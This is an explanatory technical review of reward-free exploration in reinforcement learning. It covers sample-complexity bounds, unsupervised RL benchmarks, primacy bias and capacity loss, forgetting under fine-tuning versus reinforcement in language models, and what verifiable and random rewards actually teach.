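| Nothing: it may be any reward, chosen after exploration | S²AH³/ε² |
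| It comes from a polynomially long list, fixed independently of exploration | SAH³/ε² |
| The agent knows it from the start | SAH³/ε² |

Dividing the first row by the second leaves S, so with S = 100, preparing for arbitrary rewards takes 100 times as much exploration in the leading term. These are orders of growth that omit constants and logarithms and describe the hardest environments, so a particular maze with 100 places may not need 100 times as much exploration.

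The second term, which is SHε times as large as the first, can also cancel the advantage. With 100 states and 10 steps per episode, the two terms are equal at ε = 0.001, a very strict standard when the return can be as high as 10. At ε = 0.1, the second term is 100 times the first, and the total is about as large as for arbitrary rewards. This is still a great improvement on the best earlier result, from 2024, in which the second term was H⁶A⁴S⁴/ε. With two actions, that term would have dominated until ε fell to about one ten-billionth. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that a gap remains between their method and the known lower bound when the required accuracy is low.

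The method of exploration also makes a large difference in this theory. Ridel and Cohen's agent receives a bonus of 1/(c + N) for an action it has tried N times in a given state and step, where c is a constant. Jin and colleagues calculated that the guarantee for an earlier method, which maximised the entropy of the agent's visits, would grow with S⁵ instead of S².

The bounds also suggest that an exploration phase covering every possible reward is justified at around S tasks, because a reward-driven agent that starts again for each task would then need the same order of experience in total. If the tasks come from a list fixed in advance, the leading term of the bound for exploration is no larger than that for the first task alone.

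### States that share features

In a table of states, nothing that the agent learns about one state applies to another. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, examined a model in which states do share information. Each pair of state and action has a known list of d features, φ(s, a), and the transition probabilities depend on them linearly:

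p(s′ given s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

The agent has to learn μ. The reward is also a linear function of the features, so for any such reward, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its d features. A different reward changes the weights, but the agent can estimate them from the same data, as long as it has tried actions in all the directions in which the features vary. A maze with a million squares and ten features has only ten such directions.

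In this model, the agent can prepare for arbitrary rewards in on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes. With a known reward, the worst case still takes at least d²H²/ε². The number of features enters both formulas in the same way and the number of states enters neither, so the penalty of S is gone. (The powers of H differ, and the proofs leave open whether knowing the reward helps in long episodes.)

The penalty disappears because knowing the reward no longer reduces the exploration needed in the worst case. In a tabular environment, an agent that knows the reward can concentrate on the transitions that lead to high reward and learn the others only roughly. In the hardest linear environments, as Wagenmaker and colleagues put it, the agent must still explore all transitions. A known reward does help in some easier linear environments, such as tabular ones, which have one feature for each state-action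 pair.

These results assume that the agent is given the right features. In *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning Under Low-Rank MDPs*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied agents that have to learn the features themselves. Any algorithm then needs at least on the order of HdA/ε² episodes, which adds a factor of A, the number of actions, compared with known features. For example, a robot with 1,000 possible actions described by 10 known features can work out the effects of all 1,000 by trying about 10 well-chosen ones. If it doesn't know the features, any untried action might have features unlike those of the rest, so the number it has to try grows with the total number of actions.

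The agent needs the extra experience because the features are unknown, and this bound doesn't measure how much experience a known reward would save. Cheng and colleagues also have to assume that the agent's set of candidate models includes the true one. An agent with a neural network usually has to learn its features, so it is more like the robot without a feature list than the one with it. But no bound for exact linear structure can predict how many steps such an agent will need, so researchers have to measure that.

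### Two million steps of exploration, 100,000 of practice

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, a standard test of how fast agents learn a task after unsupervised exploration. An agent first explores for 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then has 100,000 steps to practise a given task. There are twelve tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. A score of 100% means the agent matches one that trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

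The eight exploration methods in the study used the same underlying learning algorithm but different intrinsic rewards. The best reached 40% to 70%. Agents that received positions and joint angles directly often did about as well when they practised for 100,000 steps from random weights as when they explored first. Exploration helped more clearly with camera images, though scores were lower overall. In 9 of 18 experiments, longer exploration did not improve the later result or made it worse. Laskin and colleagues saw this as possibly the biggest drawback of the existing methods.

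These agents had no world model. They took their policy, their values and their image-processing layers into the new task but not their stored experience. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, argued that this was the problem, because all the components had depended on an intrinsic reward that no longer applied. A world model remains correct when the reward changes, so they gave the explorers one and compared the results when all agents learned from images:

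| Agent | Explored first | World model | Score after 100,000 task steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 17.7% |
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | 28.2% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Yes | No | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 76.6% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' agent | Yes | Yes | 93.6% |

Exploration added about 21 points without a world model and 48 points with one. The agents also differ in other respects, so the world model may not account for all of the difference, but the result is consistent with the idea that exploration helps when the agent can keep what it has learned. With world models, longer exploration improved overall results for every family of intrinsic reward.

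The last increase, from 76.6% to 93.6%, came partly from choosing more carefully what to keep. Rajeswar and colleagues always kept the world model and discarded the old values. They kept the exploring policy for the two walking robots, whose tasks provide frequent rewards. They discarded it for the arm, which gets a reward only near its target, because a policy that has learned to move far from the start may keep missing the target. They also changed the curiosity reward and had the agent compare imagined sequences of actions before each step.

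The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest. In 2022, *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still reported that pretraining had not had a significant impact on the field, unlike in image and language processing. A score of 93.6% left little room for improvement on the benchmark's twelve tasks, and researchers have since used a wider range of tests. *SEMDICE* (2025), which presents an entropy-maximising method, still uses the original twelve. It reports broader coverage than the older methods and faster adaptation than those based on curiosity or entropy. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 16 tasks with four simulated bodies, but its agents learn from fixed recordings of earlier explorers, so the test measures how well they use exploration data, not how fast they collect it. *Unsupervised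 Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses computer-generated grid worlds with varying rules, objects and goals, and tests agents after both short and long practice.

There is therefore no single current score to compare with the 93.6%. The broadest recent comparison, by Keller and colleagues, covers 24 intrinsic rewards. Learning speed can be measured by how much better an explorer is after a fixed amount of practice, or by how much practice it saves in reaching a fixed score, and the two measures can favor different rewards. For the walker with body sensors, random network distillation gave the highest score for a fixed amount of practice, while prediction error with inverse-dynamics features saved the most steps. In Craftax-Classic, Never Give Up was best on both measures and reduced the necessary practice by a factor of 6.2.

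### When exploration repays its cost

The factor of 6.2 leaves out the exploration. Let E be the number of steps spent exploring, t the practice an explorer needs for each task, and T the practice a new agent needs to reach the same score. Exploring once and then learning N tasks costs E + Nt steps, and learning each task from scratch costs NT. Exploration is cheaper when

N > E/(T − t)

In Craftax-Classic, E is 5 million, t is 0.5 million and T is about 3.11 million, so N has to be greater than 1.92.

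| Number of tasks | Explore once, then practise | Start from scratch each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 million steps | 3.11 million steps |
| 2 | 6.0 million steps | 6.22 million steps |
| 3 | 6.5 million steps | 9.33 million steps |

Exploration takes more training than it saves on one task. Over two tasks it would save slightly more than it takes, and over three clearly more, if later tasks gain as much as the first. Keller and colleagues measured only one task in this game, and a second might depend on parts of the game that the explorer never reached.

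The calculation also favours exploration because it uses the best of 72 combinations of intrinsic reward and world model. A designer who doesn't know in advance which one is best may have to try several. If that takes three attempts at 5 million steps each, exploration saves steps overall only from the sixth task on. A reward-driven agent can also reuse its world model from the first task, which can help with the second, for example when a walker that has learned to stand has to learn to walk. Any such help makes T smaller for later tasks, so it takes more tasks before exploration saves steps.

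On the older benchmark, the same formula gives a similar answer. Exploration takes 2 million steps once, plus 100,000 steps of practice per task, while an agent trained on the task takes 2 million steps for each one. Exploring first would therefore take fewer steps in total once there are two tasks, and all four tasks for one body would take 2.4 million steps instead of 8 million. But this holds only if the explorers match the task-trained agents, and the first ones fell well short. An agent trained on the task may also reach 70% of its final score long before 2 million steps. The Craftax comparison is fairer because it counts the steps to an equal score.

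The comparisons so far assume that every step costs the same. Ridel and Cohen mention costly feedback as one reason to explore without a reward, and a practice step can cost more than an exploration step if, for example, a person has to judge the result. If a practice step costs twice as much, learning the first task in Craftax costs the equivalent of 5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6 million exploration steps for the explorer and 2 × 3.11 = 6.22 million for the agent that starts from scratch. In that case, exploring first is cheaper even for a single task.

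## How stable each regime is

Exploring once for several tasks saves steps only if the agent still has its knowledge when the later tasks arrive and can still learn from them. Both are matters of stability, which here covers convergence, retention and plasticity. Training converges if the agent's estimates settle down instead of swinging or growing without limit. Retention means that old associations survive new learning, so an agent that has learned the way to R can still find L. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning new things after earlier training. Permanently freezing a network's weights preserves everything it has learned but removes its plasticity.

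### Moving value targets

While the agent in the junction maze was learning, the target for the value of leaving S rose from run to run, even though the food stayed in L. The target rose because it is 0.9 times the agent's estimate for J, which was still improving.

In a table this only delays learning, because changing one value doesn't affect the others. In a neural network the values share weights. Suppose the maze contains no reward, so every true value is 0, and a very small network with one weight w estimates V(S) = w and V(J) = 2w. The step from S to J then has a temporal-difference error of 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w. If w is positive, the agent raises it, which raises the target more than the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so a weight of 0.01 grows to 22 after 100 updates.

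The same agent is stable if it learns equally often from the last step of the run, out of J. That step has an error of −2w, and its update multiplies w by 0.6. An agent that learns from each step as it walks through the maze makes both updates equally often, but one that learns from stored or borrowed transitions may not. A common remedy is a target network, a second copy of the weights that changes more slowly and is used to compute the targets. In this example, it would only slow the growth, because w would approach 1.8 times the copy's value, the copy would catch up, and the process would repeat.

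Training targets move when a method corrects one estimate with another, whether or not it uses reward. The successor representation does this, so its targets move even though it contains no reward. A world model that predicts raw observations has fixed targets as long as the environment's rules stay the same, but if it predicts learned features, its targets shift whenever the features do.

### Too much learning from early experience

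Many agents keep their transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so they train more often on early transitions than on later ones. If an agent draws one stored transition at random after every step, over 1,000 steps it draws the first transition about 7.5 times on average, and one from the middle of training 0.7 times.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named this tendency to overfit early experience in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and tested an extreme case. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run collected 100 transitions, and the researchers updated its networks 100,000 times on these alone. They then trained it normally, but it still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

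An agent that has learned badly also behaves badly, so the data it collects later might explain its continued poor performance. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues took a less extreme agent, which made nine updates per step and performed poorly, and gave its replay buffer to an agent with fresh weights. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The data had been good enough, but the first agent's network could no longer learn from it.

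They based their remedy on this result. At regular intervals, they reset the last layers of the agent's networks to random weights, or the whole network if it was small, but kept the replay buffer. The table shows the average of the middle half of the results. A human player would score 1 on the Atari games, and the maximum on the robot tasks is 1,000.

| Agent | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
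|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC | Simulated robots, body sensors | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Simulated robots, camera images | 569 | 762 |

Performance collapses after each reset but can return to its old level within a few thousand steps, because the agent relearns from the buffer. When the researchers also emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and at 32 updates they more than doubled SAC's performance. They had no major benefit on a running task that the agent already learned reliably.

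Resets also rescued agents whose value estimates had failed to converge. In one task, a walker only had to stand, but its value estimates were wildly inflated, as in the example with one weight, and further training did not bring them down. In another, an agent had to swing up a pole and received a reward only near the top. It had explored enough to reach the goal in about 2% of its stored runs, but it could not learn from those rewards and made no progress.

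This mechanism doesn't depend on a designer supplying the reward, so an exploring agent that trains too often on a small early buffer should be at similar risk. Long training inside a frozen world model had a related effect on the Craftax agents, making their policies less able to adapt to the real game. Keller and colleagues' 2026 adaptation method also resembled a reset, since it started the task policy from scratch.

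### Losing the ability to learn

Every new source of reward and every revised estimate gives the network a slightly different function to fit. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) asked whether a long series of these changes gradually reduces a network's ability to fit new functions.

They first tested this without any reinforcement learning. A network learned to reproduce arbitrary numbers that a second, random network had assigned to 1,000 images of handwritten digits. After a fixed amount of training, the researchers replaced these targets with new ones, and they repeated this for 30 rounds. Small networks fitted the later targets less and less well, but networks with about a million weights, a thousand for every image, improved. In most Atari games, agents also became modestly worse at fitting random targets as their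 training went on.

The more serious losses occurred when reward was rare. Lyle and colleagues measured how well an agent's network distinguishes states by looking at its features, the outputs of its last hidden layer. They put the features of n states into the rows of a matrix Φ and counted

rank = number of singular values of Φ/√n that exceed a threshold ε

A singular value measures how large the features are along one direction, so the rank is roughly the number of independent directions the network uses. The rank is at most 1 if every state has the same features, and 0 if all features are close to 0. In Pong, where players score often, the rank did not consistently decline. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long sequence of moves before the first reward, it fell in several agents and collapsed in some.

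A network that shrinks its features while the agent finds no reward can learn more slowly once reward appears. In a network with one feature φ and one weight w, the value estimate is wφ. Until the agent finds reward, the correct estimate is 0 everywhere, and the network can reach it by shrinking the weight, the feature or both. Suppose the agent then finds food worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. If w = 0 and φ = 1, the first update raises both w and the estimate to 0.5. If w = 0 and φ = 0.01, the first update raises w to only 0.005 and the estimate to 0.00005, which is 10,000 times smaller, even though both networks' estimates were correct before the food appeared.

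To prevent the collapse, Lyle and colleagues added ten extra outputs to the network and trained them to stay at a fixed multiple of their initial values. The extra outputs have no use in the game, but the network cannot produce them without keeping varied features. In Montezuma's Revenge, a simple agent that explored only with the ε-greedy rule had scored 0 throughout training. With the extra outputs, it finished ahead of Rainbow, a more advanced agent with a better exploration method. Adding them to Rainbow improved its overall results across 57 games but slowed learning in some, including Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed most of these losses, which suggests that the extra outputs had been taking up capacity needed for learning those games.

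A high rank did not guarantee success, because an agent can distinguish every state and still explore badly. But in a version of Pong with rarer rewards, one agent began to learn only after its features recovered from a collapse.

Agents that learn from prediction have an advantage here, because their targets are seldom all 0. When Lyle and colleagues had agents predict randomly generated reward signals in addition to the score, their features kept a higher rank and they did better in Montezuma's Revenge. The extra task could interfere with learning in games with frequent rewards. The agents still chose their actions to increase the score, so these results are evidence about the teaching signal, not about exploration.

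### Intrinsic rewards that change as the agent learns

Food in L is worth 1 on the first visit and on the hundredth. A novelty bonus of 1/√n falls from 1 to 0.1 over the same visits, so an exploring agent has to estimate values while the reward is changing.

In active pre-training, which rewards a state for its distance from the most similar states in memory, the reward changes for two reasons. Each visit adds a memory nearby, which lowers the reward for coming back. The agent also keeps retraining the features it uses to measure distance. If retraining doubles an average distance of 9, the reward rises from 2.3 to 2.9 although the agent has not moved. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) lists this shifting reward among the method's difficulties. The agent recalculates the reward whenever it reuses a stored transition, so it does not learn from outdated rewards. However, the values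 it learned from earlier rewards persist until new updates correct them. Language models that generate their own rewards can have a worse problem, in which training collapses.

Fading novelty can also lead an agent away from the places it knows least. Suppose J now opens onto two corridors. The left one has 20 rooms, but the agent has always turned back after the fifth and has visited those five rooms 100 times each. The right one has 10 rooms and is new. With a discount of 0.9, the agent's value for the left corridor is

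0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) = 0.41

The 15 unseen rooms add nothing, because the agent has never received a bonus there. A random turn then takes it into the right corridor, where every room earns a bonus of 1, and it learns to go right. After 100 trips to the far end, the right corridor is still worth 0.65, only because it contains more rooms with a small bonus. The agent keeps preferring the right corridor until it has made about 250 trips, even though nothing there is new any more. By then, a network may have overwritten much of what it learned about the left corridor, including how to get to the fifth room.

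The explorer in the lock with twenty turns avoided this by recording in its world model where its knowledge ended and deliberately going back there. A designer can also give unvisited rooms a high initial value, so that the agent is drawn to the frontier before it has crossed it. Both methods require the agent to store something about the frontier besides the bonuses it has collected on the way.

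### What task training does to earlier exploration

When a task arrives, the designer usually fine-tunes the explorer's networks, continuing training from the existing weights with the new reward. This can damage what the agent learned while exploring. Suppose a network's outputs for the left and right turns are a + c and b + c, and all three weights are 0.5, so both outputs are 1. Task training on left turns then raises the left output to 2 by adding 0.5 to both a and c. The right output rises to 1.5 because it shares c, although the agent has not turned right and nothing has changed there. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when such side effects destroy earlier abilities.

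Liu and Abbeel warned that fine-tuning a whole explorer makes it prone to this, and suggested leaving the explorer unchanged and combining it with a new network. In their Atari experiments, agents explored for 250 million steps and then trained on the game score for 100,000. The method did less well in games with frequent rewards. Liu and Abbeel suspected that this was because the agent began the task with values learned from a reward of a different scale.

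When Liu and Abbeel reset the output layers of the policy and value networks before the task, scores fell in four of five games, for example from 2,615 to 1,755 in Alien. The agents that did benefit from resets had a buffer full of experience with the task to relearn from. An explorer starting its first task has no rewarded experience, which may be why losing those layers lowered its scores. With three runs per game, the result is only suggestive.

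### The dispute over forgetting in language models

Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning protects a language model's earlier abilities. They usually compare it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers supplied by someone else. The loss for a supplied answer y to a prompt x is −log π(y given x), where π(y given x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program scores each one as right or wrong. Both methods train the model on a task, so the comparison does not cover unsupervised exploration.

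The argument turns on how far training moves a model's answers, which researchers measure with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

It is 0 when the distributions p and q agree, and swapping them can change its value. Suppose a question has two correct answers, B and C, and one wrong answer, A. Both trained models below answer correctly 98% of the time.

| Model | A (wrong) | B | C | KL from the original |
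|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Keeps its preference for B | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Has learned to answer C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 2.72 |

The first trained model could come from reinforcement, which would mostly reward the B answers the model already gave. The second could come from imitating a teacher who always writes C.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that this difference explains forgetting. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a larger robot model on picking up a can. They tried many settings for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between gaining the new ability and keeping old ones. Old abilities stayed nearly constant as the new one improved with reinforcement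 learning, but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller test to find out what predicts forgetting. A network learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, and was then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could be right in many ways. The KL divergence between the original and the trained network, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

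In the small test, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which fully correct labels were closest to the network's original answers, which would be impractical in a language model. A network trained on these labels with supervised fine-tuning forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement, so good retention did not require reward, provided that the supplied answers were close to the network's own.

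Reinforcement learning usually keeps a model close to its starting policy because it uses on-policy data, meaning the model's own current answers. In a comparison of four methods on the science questions, the two that trained on these answers caused less forgetting than the two that used outside answers. Whether a method also learned from wrong answers made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying conditions, that policy gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the correct policy closest to the starting one.

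Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data with four models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer general knowledge questions or solve Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the changes in percentage points were:

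| Trained on | Method | Gain on that task | Average loss on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Supervised fine-tuning | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| Instructions | Reinforcement (GRPO) | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | Supervised fine-tuning | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| General knowledge | Reinforcement (GRPO) | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | Supervised fine-tuning | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Countdown | Reinforcement (GRPO) | 60.4 | −0.5 |

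GRPO is a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues removed parts of it to see which part prevented forgetting. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. Models trained with plain REINFORCE learned less on most tasks but also forgot little. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning also forgot little if they wrote new answers before each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones.

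One of their results is hard to reconcile with the explanation in *RL's Razor*. A model forgot a great deal when it wrote its answers only once, before training, and then learned from the correct ones. Yet according to a proof by Shenfeld and colleagues, filtering a model's own answers in this way gives the target closest to the original model. Training on a limited sample must have moved the model well beyond that target. Consistent with this, one small model had a KL divergence of 39 after such training on general knowledge, compared with 4 after GRPO. KL also predicted forgetting less well here, with a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation.

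A model can overshoot its target if each update is too large. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied the learning rate, which scales the updates, separately from the source of the data. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next word or word fragment. Either the student or the teacher can write the text on which they are compared, so the researchers could switch between on-policy and outside data without changing anything else. They also varied the direction of the KL divergence in the loss. The main students had about 1 billion weights and learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with three runs per setting.

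At the lower learning rate, average performance on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, regardless of who wrote the training text. At a rate five times as high, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In tests of more closely spaced learning rates on Countdown, students that trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. The lower rate did not necessarily reduce accuracy on the new task. With the loss that penalises a student for missing answers to which the teacher assigns high probability, students reached 71% to 73% at both rates and with both sources of text.

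The one consistent benefit of on-policy data was that students trained on their own text scored roughly 10 to 15 percentage points higher on a harder version of Countdown. This lead did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

These findings do not refute the two earlier studies, because distillation is a gentler form of imitation. The teacher gives a probability for every possible continuation, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives a single answer. This may be why the low rate worked. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning to a tenth, the model forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data. Their 8-billion-weight model also lost 36.4 points after Countdown training, even though its learning rate was half the lower rate used by Piskorz and colleagues. Rates are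 hard to compare between models of different sizes, but a low rate evidently does not prevent forgetting under every kind of imitation. It is also unclear whether the new result holds for larger students, since none of those tested had more than 1.5 billion weights.

Even if on-policy data protects old abilities, the protection does not come from reward itself. In the distillation experiments, a student could train on its own text without reward, and in the digit test, well-chosen labels outperformed reinforcement. An agent driven by curiosity also learns from its own behaviour and might gain the same protection, but its policy has to keep moving towards whatever is still new. None of the three studies trained such an agent.

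## Rewarded and unrewarded learning in language models

The language models in the forgetting experiments did most of their learning in pretraining, before any program scored their answers. In pretraining, a model predicts each token (a word or word fragment) from the tokens before it. The loss is the same as for the world model in the junction maze, except that the model predicts the next token instead of the next room. The model can learn from every token, whether or not what it learns will be useful for a later task.

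Pretraining needs no task reward, but it isn't exploration either, because the model's predictions don't affect which text it is trained on next. The text may describe many actions and their results, but the model performs none of them.

A model produces its own training data only in a later phase, when it learns from the answers it writes or the actions it takes. The maze agents started with no habits, but by this phase the model already has strong ones, so it is hard to tell whether a reward has taught it something or has only made an existing habit more frequent.

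### Four answers to one question

When a program scores a model's answers, as in the forgetting experiments, the method is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits mathematics problems with known answers and code with unit tests, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer i is

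A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

If the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training then makes every token of the first answer more likely and the tokens of the other three less likely. This reinforces even pointless or faulty steps in the correct answer. With two correct answers out of four, the advantages are 1 and −1, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when fewer of the answers are correct.

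If all four answers are wrong, or all four are correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. (Programmers add a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) In either case the reward does not change the model. A model that solves a problem one time in ten gets four equal scores in 66% of its groups, and one that solves it one time in a hundred gets them in 96%. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. The reward-driven agent at the lock with twenty turns had the same difficulty.

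### Whether reward adds abilities

If a model has to solve a problem by itself before reward can reinforce the solution, RLVR may only make the model better at finding answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

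pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But the base model would almost certainly solve both problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model would solve only A, so the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

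Yue and colleagues found that models trained with rewards did better than their base models on a single attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and image reasoning, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

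A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain correct answers in programming, where a solution has to pass every unit test.

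They then used perplexity to measure how predictable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. Perplexity is 2 if the geometric mean of the probabilities the base model gives the tokens is 0.5, and lower if the text is more predictable. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, like those the base model tends to write. This test covered only two problems with 16 solutions each, so the pass@k results are stronger evidence.

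By contrast, a model trained by distillation, on a stronger model's written solutions, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Imitation can give a model solutions it would not have found, whereas a model trained with RLVR has to find solutions itself.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for a corresponding difference inside the network. They traced which attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, contributed to solving mathematics problems. When a small Qwen model imitated written solutions, many new heads became active and most stayed active. With GRPO, few new heads became active, and these came and went as the reward fluctuated. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways. Newly active heads are not always useful, though, since switching off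 such heads in a distilled model with 7 billion weights raised its score on one competition from 40.0% to 53.3%.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that it can, and that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that base models do not produce even under extensive sampling. This claim depends on how many samples are drawn from the base model. A solution with a one-in-ten-thousand chance per attempt would be missing from 256 attempts 97% of the time, but a long training run draws far more samples than that. Prolonged training could therefore find and strengthen solutions that the base model could already produce, but too rarely for the test to detect. For a user, raising the success rate from one in ten thousand to one in two may matter more than whether the ability is new.

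Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 in another way. They first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem. They then picked ten problems that the model had solved only after many attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve, and trained it on a teacher's written solutions to these. Next they applied GRPO, and they repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In their title, Cai and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with the new capacity, but the teacher supplied the first solutions, which fits Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation. Still, the result suggests that a few well-chosen examples can give reward-driven training enough to build on.

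### Partial credit

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, directly varied how likely a model was to succeed before training. Their simplest task rewarded a model only for writing out a particular film quotation in full. A model that produced it in 3.5% of attempts before training reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced the quotation learned nothing.

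They then replaced the reward with one that also gave credit for near misses, based on how many changes would turn the model's text into the quotation. With this reward, the model that had started at 0.5% reached nearly 50%. The result was similar for a competition mathematics problem, where another language model graded the answers and gave partial credit for five intermediate steps. The table shows how often a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved the problem.

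| Starting model | Before reinforcement | Reward for the final answer only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained beforehand on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained beforehand to avoid the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues say their results contradict the view that reinforcement learning cannot teach new behaviour. The results do show that the limit depends heavily on the reward, but neither behaviour was new by the standard of pass@k. A success rate of 3.9% means about five correct answers in 128 attempts. Even the quotation, at 0.5%, would have a 71% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts. When the model started at 0%, partial credit raised its average reward to about 0.6. It recovered some of the steps but never gave the right answer.

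As with the lock, the designer has to know the solution to give partial credit for its steps. Such a reward may be impossible to write for a problem that nobody has solved.

### Random and wrong rewards

Making a reward meaningless is one way to test how much a model learns from it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and measured its gain on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

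| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: rewards were random | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

A random reward should change nothing on average. Because it is independent of the answer, the average policy gradient is the average of (r − b) times the average of ∇ log π, and the latter is always 0. Yet in Qwen models, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. In other model families, such as Llama and OLMo2, they often produced no gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, reports that the Qwen gains largely vanished on a 2025 competition and describes three competing explanations.

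Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit that GRPO places on how far each update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to exceed 1.08 to be clipped, which is impossible, so the limit never stops it from rising. Clipping can therefore strengthen habits the model already has, even if the rewards are random. One such habit in the Qwen model was reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well on these problems.

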